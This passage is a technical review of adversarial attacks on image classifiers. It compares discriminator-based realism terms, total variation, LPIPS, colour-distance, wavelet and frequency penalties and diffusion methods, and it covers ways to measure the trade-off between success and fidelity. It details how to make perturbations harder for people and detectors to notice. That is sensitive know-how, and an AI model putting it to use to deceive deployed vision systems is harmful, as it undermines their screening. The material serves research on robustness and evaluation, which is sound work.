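*Balancing Image Quality and Attack Effectiveness in Computer Vision*, a master's dissertation by Areia (2025), develops two systems that output a complete new version of a photograph instead of a perturbation to add to it. Both learn from photographs that existing attacks have perturbed, and neither trains against the classifiers it later has to fool. The test photographs show ten breeds of dog. The fooling rate is the share of photographs that a classifier gets wrong after the attack, among those it got right before.

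The earlier system's fooling rate of 91.21% is much less impressive than it sounds, because Areia found that the images were often unrecognisable, with little more than silhouettes and colours left. A classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common breeds is wrong 90% of the time, so one would expect a rate near 90% if the dogs were no longer recognisable. Consistent with this explanation, the fooling rate stayed between about 87% and 91% for all four source attacks, whether the perturbations in the training images had a magnitude of 0.01 or 0.20. A later table in the dissertation gives this system an average of 95.9% in one setting, which is higher than its stated maximum.

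The second system, MOSA-GAN, has two discriminators. One learns to distinguish clean photographs from generated ones and acts as the realism term. The other rewards the generator for reproducing features of the perturbed training images, so it replaces an attack loss.

Areia calls the realism discriminator a PatchGAN, but the printed code shows that it is in effect a whole-image discriminator that gives four scores. Six convolutions with a stride of 2 shrink a 128 by 128 image to a 2 by 2 grid, and a final 3 by 3 convolution then produces the four outputs. Working backwards from one output through the layers, as for the pix2pix discriminator, gives regions 3, 8, 18, 38, 78, 158 and 318 pixels wide. The input region is therefore wider than the image, and each output depends on the entire photograph.

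MOSA-GAN's fooling rate averaged 74.4%, according to Areia, and the 89.63% in the abstract is a peak. The abstract also reports LPIPS and FID scores "as low as 0.23 and 0.25", but the FID is really 25, because Areia divided the scores by 100 to fit them on a chart. Stronger perturbations generally raised the fooling rate and worsened both quality scores, so the highest fooling rate and the best image quality probably come from different settings.

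Even so, the images are far better than those of the earlier system. Average FID fell from 251–275 to 33–37, and LPIPS fell from 0.53–0.66 to 0.24–0.31. The discriminators may not be the reason, because Areia also replaced the generator. The earlier generator rebuilt each photograph from only 100 numbers, which is bound to lose most of the detail. The new one works from the photograph itself and at twice the resolution.

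Areia then varied the weights of the two discriminators. Averaged over the four source attacks, the results were:

| Weight of realism discriminator | Weight of other discriminator | Fooling rate | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 33.9% | 22.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 61.7% | 27.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 74.4% | 37.0 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 80.1% | 44.3 | 0.39 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 87.4% | 51.0 | 0.49 |

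This comes close to a trade-off curve and shows that the weights control the balance between attack strength and quality. It does not isolate the effect of the realism discriminator, because the two weights always add up to 1. Removing only that discriminator from the chosen setting would give weights of 0 and 0.35, but Areia tested 0 and 1. The worse images in the last row could come from losing the realism discriminator, from nearly tripling the other weight, or from both.

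In the first row, the discriminator that rewards attack features had no weight, yet the system still fooled the classifiers on a third of the photographs, probably because passing a photograph through the generator damages it. The same damage, rather than a successful attack, may account for part of every other fooling rate in the table.

### Passing the discriminator and looking natural

Even a clean ablation would not settle what a good discriminator score means. An output close to 0.5 shows that the generator has succeeded against the network it trained with, but a person or a detector trained afterwards might still recognise its images as adversarial.

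Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, provide a useful case, although they work with measurements over time and not with images. Perturbations are often easier to see there, because a jagged line stands out in a plot that should be smooth. They trained a discriminator to tell clean series from attacked ones, starting with strong perturbations and cutting the strength by a fifth each time its accuracy exceeded 90%. They then froze it and added it to a standard iterative attack, whose steps follow the sign of the gradient of

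L_target − α log D(x)

L_target is the target classifier's loss, D(x) is the discriminator's score for whether the series has been attacked, and α sets how much weight concealment gets. Each step is meant to both raise the classifier's loss and lower the discriminator's score.

Sokerin and colleagues measured both goals with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Efficiency is 1 minus the target classifier's F1 score, and concealability is 1 minus the discriminator's. On average over six datasets and four types of network, adding the discriminator raised concealability from 0.239 to 0.878 and lowered efficiency from 0.861 to 0.744. A variant that combines the two losses through a harmonic mean kept efficiency higher, at 0.819, with a concealability of 0.800.

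This comparison with and without a discriminator, which many image attacks lack, measures how much concealment weakens the attack. However, the same discriminator both guides the attack and measures its concealability. The attack can therefore raise its concealability score either by making the series look more natural or by exploiting a weakness in that discriminator, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

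The second route may well be easier, because a discriminator is as open to adversarial perturbations as any other network. Suppose it adds up 150 measurements, each multiplied by a weight with an average magnitude of 1, and turns the sum into a probability with a sigmoid function. Moving every measurement by just 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the sum reduces it by 1.5, which can take the output from 0.82 to 0.5 without making the series look any more natural. An attack that follows the discriminator's gradient searches for this kind of change.

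Freezing the discriminator adds to the problem, because it was trained on attacks that were not optimized to evade it and so never learned the traces left by attacks that are. In AdvGAN, the discriminator keeps learning while the generator trains. But the generator also keeps adjusting to the discriminator, so the discriminator's final score is still not an independent measurement.

The choice of settings can also favour perturbations that the discriminator fails to detect. Sokerin and colleagues tried many combinations of step size and weight and reported the one with the best score for efficiency and concealability combined. Their comparison with SGM, an earlier attack that smooths its perturbations, has a similar bias. SGM reached a concealability of 0.641, but it did not use a discriminator's gradient, so it could not exploit a discriminator's blind spots.

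An independent detector avoids these problems if it meets a few conditions. It should be trained on the attack's own output after the attack is final, so that it can learn whatever traces remain. It should preferably have a different architecture from the discriminator, because perturbations that fool one network often fool similar ones. It should be tested on images that are new to it, and the attacker should not use its scores to choose settings. If such a detector still performs no better than chance, the claim that the perturbation is hard to detect is much stronger.

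A test like this is hard to pass because any attack that raises the error rate leaves some statistical difference to find. StyleGAN2 was trained against a discriminator, yet Schwarz and colleagues could detect its faces from their highest frequencies alone. Those faces were entirely synthetic, though, and a perturbed photograph keeps most of the original's detail, so its traces could be fainter.

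Areia's tests are limited evidence that generated attacks leave patterns another network can learn. Retraining the classifiers on MOSA-GAN's images cut their average fooling rate from 74.4% to 29.1%. Blurring the images before classification, which involves no learning, cut it only to 63.3%. But a classifier can learn to label such images correctly without learning to tell them from clean ones, so a test with a detector would be stronger evidence.

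An image that a detector flags can still look natural. A checkerboard of a single pixel level on a 224 by 224 photograph would be almost impossible to see, yet it puts a magnitude of 1 into one frequency, about 28 times as much as random grain of 8 levels typically puts there. A detector that examines frequencies could therefore pick out the checkerboard easily, though a person would be far more likely to object to the grain. Conversely, a detector that examines only high frequencies will miss a broad, discoloured band across a face that any viewer would notice.

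Only human viewers can establish whether an image looks natural to people. Sokerin and colleagues show plots in which the concealed attack leaves fewer visible artefacts, but selected plots don't establish what viewers would notice. AdvGAN's study used viewers, but it tested only a very small perturbation budget and did not include a version without the discriminator. To test naturalness, viewers would have to see single images without the originals, some of them clean, and say which looked altered.

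Which test matters most depends on what the attacker is trying to get past. A perturbed photograph uploaded to a website with automatic screening has to evade detectors, including ones the website's operators train after the attack becomes known. If the goal is to protect a portrait from face swapping, the image mainly needs to look normal to friends and colleagues, and a detectable trace in the high frequencies would do no harm.

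## Other ways to penalise unnatural perturbations

A discriminator is one kind of realism term. An attacker can also write the penalty as a formula, which always gives the same image the same score and doesn't require training a second network alongside the generator. Another option is to use a network already trained to produce photographs.

### Total variation

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

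TV(x) = Σ |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|

Here x(i, j) is the value at row i and column j, and the sum runs over the whole image and all three colour channels. Grain raises total variation because it makes neighbouring pixels differ, while a uniform brightening leaves it unchanged. The formula uses only the perturbed image, so penalising total variation can encourage smoothness without requiring the result to resemble the original.

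A total variation penalty also penalises genuine texture. Suppose neighbouring pixels in foliage differ by 20 levels on average. Blurring the leaves until they differ by 15 lowers total variation by 5 per pair, as much as removing a checkerboard of ±2.5 levels from an equal area of flat sky. If the penalty has a heavy weight, training can therefore push a generator to smooth away leaves and hair.

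Applying the formula to δ instead of the perturbed image avoids this, because unchanged texture then adds nothing to the penalty. But grain adds the same amount in gravel as in sky, so the penalty no longer pushes it towards texture that would hide it. Broad patterns also still add little. A change that rises smoothly from −8 levels at the left edge to +8 at the right adds 16 to each row's total, while the 8-level checkerboard adds 16 for every pair of neighbours, or 3,568 in a row of 224 pixels.

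Defenders also use total variation. In *DASH*, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) tested attacks against several defences, including one that lowers an image's total variation before classification. A smooth perturbation should survive this defence better than a grainy one.

### Perceptual and colour distances

To use LPIPS as a training penalty, the program compares the clean and perturbed images in four steps:

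1. Run both images through a fixed, trained network and keep the features from several layers.
2. Scale the list of features at each position to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's features from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight fitted to human judgements, and square the results.
4. Average over all positions and add up the layers.

The second step gives LPIPS a rough form of masking. Suppose a perturbation adds (0, 1) to the features at two positions. The scaled features move by only about 0.10 where texture has produced strong features, such as (10, 0), but by about 0.77 where a smooth area has produced weak ones, such as (1, 0).

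A program can enforce an L∞ bound by clipping each value separately, but Nafi and colleagues point out that it cannot strictly clip an image to a chosen LPIPS or SSIM, so these measures can act only as soft bounds. An attack that follows LPIPS's gradient, like one that follows a discriminator's, may also find changes that people notice but that hardly affect the network's features.

DASH puts SSIM into the loss. It runs ten existing attacks on an image, averages their outputs using learned weights, and feeds the average into the next stage, which does the same. Training minimises

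1.3 × f(x + δ) + (1 − SSIM(x, x + δ))

where f is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The averaging may reduce grain by itself, since a pixel that one attack raises by 7 levels and another lowers by 7 ends up unchanged if the two have equal weight. Nafi and colleagues show that the learned weights outperform random ones, which tests the two parts of the loss together and not the SSIM term alone.

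A colour distance instead measures how different two colours look. The standard formula, CIEDE2000, has the form

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S₁)² + (ΔC/S₂)² + (ΔH/S₃)² + R]

ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, colourfulness and hue. The S terms adjust for how sensitive people are to each difference near that colour, and R is a correction that matters mainly for blues. The penalty is the total colour difference over all pixels, so an attack can make larger changes to colours where people notice them less.

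Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested PerC-AL, an attack of this kind, on CIFAR-10 in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*. Its largest change to any value was 0.18 of the full range, or about 46 levels, against 0.06 for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Its success rate was slightly lower, at 98.3% against 100%, and its FID was worse, at 9.58 against 8.23. FID doesn't measure colour differences, so this doesn't rule out a benefit to human viewers. But the formula compares each pixel only with its original and ignores the neighbours, so an even tint and coloured grain get the same score if every pixel moves by the same colour distance.

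### Limits on frequency

A frequency limit restricts which waves a perturbation may contain. The simplest version uses a fixed mask M of ones and zeros. After each update, the program converts δ into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, sets the forbidden ones to zero and converts the result back:

δ ← DCT⁻¹(M × DCT(δ))

Sharma and colleagues used masks like this to restrict perturbations to low frequencies. Attackers who want to avoid detection also have a reason to control frequency. *MANI-Pure* (2025) found that the spectra of perturbed images match those of clean ones at low and middle frequencies but have irregular peaks at high ones. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) examined AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Its perturbations looked randomly placed in the image but left strong, localised signals in the spectrum, which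 simple classifiers such as logistic regression could learn to detect.

SSAH, the attack that Luo and colleagues developed, penalises low frequencies, which they consider more visible, and leaves high ones free. SSAH separates the frequencies with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version and the detail that the coarse version lacks. With the Haar wavelet that they used, the coarse version simply replaces the values in each 2-by-2 block of pixels with their average. The penalty is

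D = ‖φ(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₁

where φ is this averaging and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. A block that changes by (+8, +8, +8, +8) adds 32 to the penalty, while one that changes by (+8, −8, −8, +8) adds nothing.

SSAH also uses an unusual attack loss, which pushes the classifier's internal features for the perturbed image away from those of the original and towards those of the most dissimilar image in the batch. Luo and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10 with and without the wavelet penalty. The penalty improved FID from 5.73 to 5.03 and barely changed the success rate, which went from 99.96% to 99.94%. Carlini and Wagner's attack had an FID of 8.23, so the new attack loss probably accounts for more of SSAH's improvement over that attack than the penalty does.

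The classifiers in this test were undefended and the attacks had access to their gradients, so almost every attack succeeded almost every time. Success rates this high make it hard to see whether the penalty weakens the attacks, and it could weaken them much more against stronger models. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that white-box attacks adapt their frequencies to those the target model is sensitive to, and that adversarially trained models rely more on low-frequency shapes. Penalising low frequencies should therefore weaken an attack most against those models.

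The penalty also depends on the position of the blocks. A checkerboard with squares two pixels wide gets the full penalty if its squares line up with the blocks, but none if it is shifted by one pixel, although it looks the same.

Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), which Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published in *IEEE Access* in December 2025, adapts the limit to each photograph. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP makes a perturbation from the model's gradients, converts it with the discrete cosine transform, and reshapes its spectrum to follow an envelope derived from the photograph's spectrum. In a simplified version of this rule, each frequency in δ could be at most, say, 2% as strong as the same frequency in the photograph. The perturbation could then contain almost no fine grain in a picture of clear sky, and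 much more in a picture of gravel.

A photograph that contains both gravel and sky is harder to handle. If the envelope comes from the spectrum of the whole image, the gravel raises the limit on high frequencies everywhere, so the perturbation can add grain to the sky. Computing a separate envelope for each small block would reduce this problem. The overall shape of a spectrum also doesn't specify where the light and dark parts of each wave fall. Random noise with the spectrum of a typical photograph looks like soft blotches, because most of a photograph's strength is in low frequencies.

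Doshisha University reports, without giving figures, that IFAP's images were closer to the originals in structure and texture than those of existing attacks, and that its perturbations survived JPEG compression and blurring better. The study introduced a metric, Frequency Cosine Similarity, which measures how closely the shape of the noise's spectrum matches that of the image. IFAP should score well on this metric by design, so a high score does not show that its images look natural to people.

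### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Its developers train it on photographs with noise added, so it learns which images are plausible. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, catalogue eighteen papers that use diffusion models against image classifiers. One of the established recipes relies on DDIM inversion, a procedure that finds the starting noise from which a particular model would recreate a given photograph:

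1. Invert the clean photograph to obtain its starting noise.
2. Alter that noise slightly.
3. Run the diffusion model to turn the altered noise back into an image.
4. Give the image to the classifier, trace the gradient of its loss back through the denoising steps to the starting noise, and repeat from the second step.

In another method, the attacker uses the classifier's gradient to steer the image during denoising. Neither method needs a separate formula for naturalness, because the diffusion model tends to turn any input into a plausible image. But it may also redraw details that didn't need to change for the attack. Both methods therefore suit an attacker who cares more about naturalness than about fidelity to the original image.

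The attack also takes a lot of computation. With 20 denoising steps and 30 updates, it makes 600 forward and 600 backward passes through a large network. A ten-step PGD attack makes ten of each through the classifier alone, and a trained generator needs only one forward pass. Tracing the gradient also takes a lot of memory, because the program has to store the intermediate results of every denoising step. Working through the steps in segments and recomputing results as needed saves memory but takes longer.

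So far, the extra computation has not guaranteed better results. Nafi and colleagues tested the diffusion attack DiffAttack on an adversarially trained classifier of small CIFAR-100 images, with and without further defences. DiffAttack succeeded 77.2% of the time on average, with an SSIM of 0.912, while DASH reached 99.8% and 0.944 without a diffusion model. These results are stronger evidence about attack success and fidelity than about naturalness, because SSIM falls with any redrawn detail, however natural, and DASH was trained to raise SSIM.

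### Weighting the penalty in sticker attacks

Two studies of adversarial stickers tested how much the penalties themselves contribute. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, aimed for a sticker that people would not notice at all. Their penalty multiplies each pixel's change by a sensitivity

Sens = 1/(σ + λ), where σ = √min(σₓ, σᵧ)

and averages over the sticker. Here σₓ and σᵧ measure how much nearby values vary horizontally and vertically, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Changes cost more in smooth areas than in textured ones. Because the formula takes the smaller variation, a straight roofline counts as smooth, since values vary across it but not along it.

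Dutta and Zhang varied the weight of this penalty in attacks that made a classifier label photographs "toaster". LPIPS here covers only the area of the sticker:

| Weight | Success rate | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 0.111 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 0.110 |
| 4 | 98.9% | 0.109 |
| 7 | 98.8% | 0.108 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0.108 |
| 13 | 99.0% | 0.110 |

They interpret this as a trade-off in which a heavier penalty hides the sticker better but slightly lowers success, until very large weights disrupt training. The evidence for a trade-off is weak, because the drop from 99.0% to 98.8% amounts to two of the 1,000 test photographs, and success was highest at a weight of 10.

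The rule for updating pixels had a much larger effect. At each step, IAP averages the gradient over the three colours and changes each colour value in proportion to its current level. A pixel of (200, 100, 50) might become (208, 104, 52), which is brighter but keeps the colour balance. The rule also divides by the sensitivity, so textured areas change faster. When Dutta and Zhang replaced the rule with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts each colour separately, success rose from 99.4% to 100%, but LPIPS rose from 0.070 to 0.662. The penalty may have made so little difference because the update rule already used the same sensitivity map.

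In the human study of IAP, 28 people each compared 20 pairs of clean and altered images. They correctly identified 4.2% of the IAP images but 94.5% of those from a version of PGD confined to a square. The PGD version could change each value by at most 16 levels, while IAP had no limit, so the norm bound again predicted visibility poorly. But IAP's stickers usually also had a smaller average error, so the location of the changes does not fully explain the gap.

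Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, removed whole terms instead of varying their weights. Their generator G turns a starting picture s into a sticker, and training minimises

L = −log P(target) + λ₁‖G(s) − s‖² + λ₂‖F(G(s)) − F(s)‖²

P(target) is the probability the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen label, and F extracts features from the classifier VGG16. The two penalties keep the sticker's pixels and features close to those of the starting picture. Kazoom and colleagues call the system a conditional GAN, but this objective contains no discriminator loss.

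| Training loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Attack loss only | 73.84% |
| Attack loss + pixel penalty | 75.73% |
| Attack loss + feature penalty | 74.92% |
| All three | 99.99% |

These results are for stickers placed where the classifier was most responsive. Each penalty alone added at most 2 points, but the two together added 26. As with AdvGAN's discriminator, a penalty can raise success by making training easier, but it is hard to see why that would require both. The figures for the feature penalty alone are also inconsistent. Kazoom and colleagues report that 75.21% of images received the target label but only 74.92% received any wrong label, although nearly every image with the target label should count as wrong. The ablation reports no image-quality scores, so it doesn't show whether the penalties made the stickers look more natural.

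### A checkerboard over sky and foliage

A single example shows the differences between the penalties most clearly. Suppose a photograph has nearly uniform sky at a brightness of about 200 and dark foliage at about 60, where neighbouring pixels differ by more than 12 levels. A checkerboard perturbation covers the photograph, adding 6 levels to one pixel and subtracting 6 from the next in all three colours. The masking formula that Wang and colleagues used puts the threshold for the sky at about 4.7 levels, which is below the 6-level change, so a good penalty should be large in the sky and small in the foliage.

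| Penalty | Over sky | Over foliage |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of the perturbed image | Rises by about 12 per pair | No change on average |
| Total variation of δ | 12 per pair | 12 per pair |
| LPIPS | Probably high | Probably lower |
| CIEDE2000 | About 1.5 per pixel | About 2.0 per pixel |
| SSAH's wavelet penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Spectral envelope for the whole image | Limits the pattern | Limits it equally |
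| IAP's weighted distance | 6 per pixel | 1.2 per pixel |
| Diffusion model | Probably removes the pattern | May leave some of it |
| Patch discriminator | Probably a strong response | Depends on training |

Total variation does well here because the foliage already has large differences between neighbours. The checkerboard raises about half of these differences by 12 and lowers the other half by 12, so the total stays about the same. If the formula used squared differences, the checkerboard would add about 144 per pair on average in both areas, and this advantage would disappear.

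The CIEDE2000 figures are calculated as if both areas were grey, and the IAP figures as if values varied by 1 level in the sky and 25 in the foliage. Colour distance gives the wrong order because a change of 6 levels produces a larger distance in a dark colour than in a light one, and the measure doesn't account for the leaves' texture.

SSAH's penalty is zero for the checkerboard pattern because every 2-by-2 block averages to zero. Strided layers in the target model can produce this pattern in the gradient, and SSAH's penalty alone would not train an attack to remove it.

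A patch discriminator should learn to detect the checkerboard over the sky if the generator produces it often. It may also detect the checkerboard in the foliage, where a person wouldn't notice it. IAP's formula is closer to human vision in this respect, but it gives a uniform brightening of the sky by 6 levels the same penalty as the checkerboard. Dutta and Zhang acknowledge that their method ignores neighbouring pixels during updates, so a single pixel can become unnaturally bright or dark.

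### When a patch discriminator has the advantage

A discriminator is most useful when the attacker can't predict what flaws the generator will produce. A fixed formula misses the same flaws throughout training, and the attack loss pushes the generator towards them. If a generator trained with SSAH's penalty began to produce checkerboards, an added patch discriminator would receive them as examples of altered images and could learn to penalise them.

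A discriminator can also learn differences between textures that a simple measure of variation doesn't capture. Brickwork and gravel may vary equally from pixel to pixel, so IAP's formula would allow the same change in both. But random speckle could stand out against the regular bricks while blending into the gravel. A discriminator trained on enough photographs of each could learn this difference.

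A formula is usually the better choice when the flaw is known. If a generator's transposed convolutions leave a grid at one frequency, the program can remove that frequency from δ directly, without relying on a discriminator to learn it. Formulas also suit attacks on a single image, which provide no collection of perturbed images to train a discriminator on.

Broad changes are another reason to use a formula. A patch discriminator can miss shading that varies slowly across the whole photograph, but SSAH's penalty registers it almost in full, because averaging over 2-by-2 blocks hardly alters it. If an attacker used both, the formula would penalise coarse changes and the discriminator would penalise fine ones. Fewer kinds of perturbation would then escape a penalty, but the attacker would have two weights to tune.

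## How to measure the trade-off between attack strength and fidelity

A realism term usually makes perturbed images look better but weakens the attack. Lowering the perturbation budget does the same and needs no extra network or formula. A realism term is therefore worth adding only if the images look better than those from the same attack without the term, using a smaller budget that gives the same success rate.

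Many published comparisons don't test this, and it is easy to confuse three different claims:

- Stronger attacks produce worse images than weaker ones when all of them use the same budget.
- An attack moves along its trade-off frontier, gaining fidelity by giving up success or the other way round.
- A change to an attack shifts its frontier, so that it reaches better fidelity at the same success rate.

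The trade-off frontier is the curve of the best fidelity a method reaches at each attack success rate. If the perturbation budget is the only setting, running the attack at several budgets traces the curve. Adding a discriminator would be justified only if it shifted the frontier toward higher fidelity at the same success rate.

### Moving along the frontier and shifting it

Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, attacked models that classify an image as a real photograph or the output of a particular image generator. With a budget of 2/255, 45 of 50 attacks succeeded, and the successful images had a median SSIM of 0.978 and a median LPIPS of 0.006. At 8/255, all 50 succeeded, but the median SSIM fell to between 0.80 and 0.85, depending on the target label, and the median LPIPS rose to between 0.08 and 0.14. The attack was otherwise the same, so changing the budget only moved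 it along its frontier. The amplitude test on face swapping by Huang and colleagues also traced a single frontier.

A realism term can produce the same movement while appearing to be an improvement. Suppose a generator without a realism term uses its whole budget on every colour value, so that its PSNR follows from the budget. A researcher then tests three realism terms, all at 16/255. The success rates and the PSNR values for terms A, B and C are invented:

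| Training | Budget | Success rate | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No realism term | 8/255 | 88% | 30.1 |
| No realism term | 12/255 | 95% | 26.5 |
| No realism term | 16/255 | 97% | 24.0 |
| Term A | 16/255 | 95% | 26.5 |
| Term B | 16/255 | 85% | 28.0 |
| Term C | 16/255 | 95% | 29.0 |

Only term C improves the trade-off. At 95% success, its images are 2.5 decibels closer to the originals than the plain generator's. Compared with the plain generator at 16/255, term A gains 2.5 decibels and loses 2 points of success, but it only shrinks every change by a quarter, and the plain generator gets the same result at 12/255. Term B gains 4 decibels but worsens the trade-off, because the plain generator at 8/255 beats it on both measures. If the researcher had run the plain generator only at 16/255, all three terms would have looked useful.

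A test at one budget can still be enough if the discriminator term improves both attack success and fidelity. Lowering the plain attack's budget would normally reduce its success, so a lower budget could not explain a gain in both.

PSNR could also fall when a perturbation becomes harder to see. In the earlier example of a photograph with sky and gravel, moving the perturbation into the gravel hid it better but increased its L2 norm, which lowers PSNR. A researcher should therefore draw the frontier for several metrics, including at least one for naturalness.

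### Twenty-three attacks at one budget

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide the most thorough evidence that stronger attacks look worse at the same perturbation budget. They compared 23 transfer attacks with plain PGD on 5,000 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 16/255, and scored the images using PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID and the colour distance CIEDE2000. PGD scored best on every metric except SSIM, where two versions of RFA, an attack that takes its gradients from an adversarially trained surrogate, scored higher.

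The benchmark's five attacks that use trained generators were among the most successful and the most visible. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples compared 3,000 pairs of perturbed images and also rated the generators' images as the worst. Zhao and colleagues use "discriminator" to mean the fixed classifier that the generator learns to fool. None of the five attacks has a discriminator that scores realism, so the benchmark can't show whether a PatchGAN would have made their perturbations less visible.

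Zhao and colleagues also ran the attacks at 8/255, which allows a fairer comparison. The table below shows each attack's average success rate on four models that the attacks had no access to: DenseNet-121, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and a vision transformer. DIM is the diverse inputs method, and GAPF is a generator trained to disrupt a classifier's internal features.

| Attack | Budget | Success rate | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
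|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16/255 | 54.3% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| DIM | 16/255 | 76.2% | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| DIM | 8/255 | 62.8% | 33.4 | 0.864 | 0.062 | 35.8 |
| GAPF | 16/255 | 92.7% | 25.4 | 0.641 | 0.250 | 215.2 |
| GAPF | 8/255 | 65.6% | 30.8 | 0.810 | 0.095 | 146.5 |

DIM succeeds more often than PGD with half the budget, and its images are much closer to the originals by PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, but FID slightly favours PGD. DIM averaged five gradients per step in this test, so it used more computation. GAPF at 8/255 beats PGD at 16/255 on success and the same three metrics, although its FID is more than four times as high. Zhao and colleagues attribute the high FID of such generators to adding much the same pattern to every photograph, which shifts the whole collection in one direction.

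PGD therefore looks better at 16/255 partly because it uses its budget less effectively. An attacker who needs a particular success rate would do better with a stronger attack and a smaller budget.

### Comparing attacks at the same success rate

In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images from the NeurIPS 2017 competition. They built perturbations with the gradients of ResNet-50 and ran each attack at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They then plotted success against eight image-quality metrics, giving each attack a curve instead of a single point. They call the curve a Pareto frontier, the usual name for the best available compromises between two goals.

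At 16/255, PGD's average success rate was 32%. Stronger attacks reached 32% with much smaller budgets, and at that success rate they scored better than PGD on almost all the metrics. To succeed about half the time, MI-FGSM, which accumulates gradients over successive steps, needed a budget of 22/255. MDCSMEF, a more recent attack that averages gradients from points around the current image, needed only 6/255. A budget of 6/255 guarantees a PSNR of at least 32.6 decibels, while 22/255 guarantees only 21.3.

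Dai and colleagues conclude that the conflict between transfer and image quality is an artefact of testing at a fixed budget. Their conclusion is convincing for how attacks rank against each other, but each attack still has its own trade-off, since a larger budget makes it more successful and its images worse.

Their success rate is flawed because it averages in the surrogate along with the seven unseen models. Zhao and colleagues leave the surrogate out, arguing that success on it has no bearing on transfer. If PGD fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, every time, its average over the seven unseen models would be about 22%, not 32%.

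This probably doesn't reverse the finding. A strong attack with a small budget may fool the surrogate less often than PGD does at 16/255. If so, and if the two attacks have the same average over all eight models, the strong attack must do better on the seven unseen ones. The DIM results above, which exclude the surrogate, also support the finding.

### A penalty on saturated values

Dai and colleagues also tried to shift the frontier. They observed that attacks push many colour values all the way to +ε or −ε, which they blame for coloured speckle and for ringing along edges. Their remedy, called ST for "stealthy transfer", adds a penalty on the largest change. The attack then minimises

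−J(δ) + λ‖δ‖∞

where J is the classifier's loss, ‖δ‖∞ is the L∞ norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The budget still applies as a hard limit.

The L∞ norm is awkward to use directly, because at any moment it depends only on the value or values with the largest change. ST replaces it with an equivalent expression:

λ‖δ‖∞ = max ⟨δ, z⟩ over all z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ λ

Here z is a list with one number for each colour value, ⟨δ, z⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of z. For δ = (8, −3, 2) and λ = 1, the best choice is z = (1, 0, 0), which gives 8. The program can then keep a running list of corrections, v, and update it along with the perturbation:

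1. Move δ in the direction chosen by the original attack, subtract a multiple of v, and clip the result to the budget.
2. Add to v a multiple of 2δ_new − δ_old, which extrapolates from the latest change in δ.
3. If the absolute values in v add up to more than λ, reduce each of them by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the sum is λ.

If v is (8, 6, −2) and λ is 6, the third step reduces each absolute value by up to 4 and leaves (4, 2, 0). Values that stay near the limit for several steps therefore build up the largest corrections, while values with small changes may get none.

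The largest change usually equals ε with or without the penalty. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty works by reducing the number of values at the limit, but they offer this as a plausible explanation, not a measurement. Their convergence proof doesn't cover the attacks they ran, because it assumes exact gradients and a convex loss. ST uses whatever direction the original attack supplies, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

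They added ST to seven attacks at 16/255. Each cell shows the result without ST and then with it:

| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% → 32.3% | 0.155 → 0.128 | 8.29 → 6.69 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% → 44.2% | 0.289 → 0.198 | 13.08 → 10.36 |
| MDCSMI | 46.7% → 46.9% | 0.343 → 0.317 | 23.74 → 19.88 |
| DIM | 57.1% → 57.2% | 0.296 → 0.220 | 10.34 → 8.97 |
| GRA | 74.7% → 75.2% | 0.262 → 0.213 | 7.88 → 7.43 |
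| MDCSMEF | 81.2% → 83.0% | 0.214 → 0.199 | 7.08 → 6.65 |
| OPS | 96.1% → 95.7% | 0.293 → 0.257 | 6.75 → 5.76 |

On average, LPIPS improved by 17% and NIQE by 14%. The success rate rose slightly for six attacks and fell by 0.4 points for OPS. The increases are too small to show that ST strengthens attacks. For DIM, the gain of 0.15 points amounts to 12 of 8,000 classifications. But image quality clearly improved while success rates barely changed, which is the expected result if the frontier has shifted.

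Dai and colleagues tested whether ST merely shrinks the perturbation. They held the budget at 16/255, varied the strength of the penalty, and compared the resulting curve with the one for plain MI-FGSM as its budget fell from 16/255 to 2/255. At similar image quality, the attack succeeded more often with the penalty than with a smaller budget. Very strong penalties did shrink the perturbation and weaken the attack. In the sweeps from 2/255 to 32/255, ST also did better than the original attack over most of the range for all five attacks tested.

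The size of the gain is less certain because the penalty strength was chosen separately for each attack to give the best image quality on the same 1,000 images used for the final results. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, the gains at 16/255 were smaller, averaging 7% on LPIPS and 9% on NIQE over three attacks.

They also compared ST with three attacks designed to be hard to see. At a success rate of about 63%, with the vision transformer as the surrogate, the results were:

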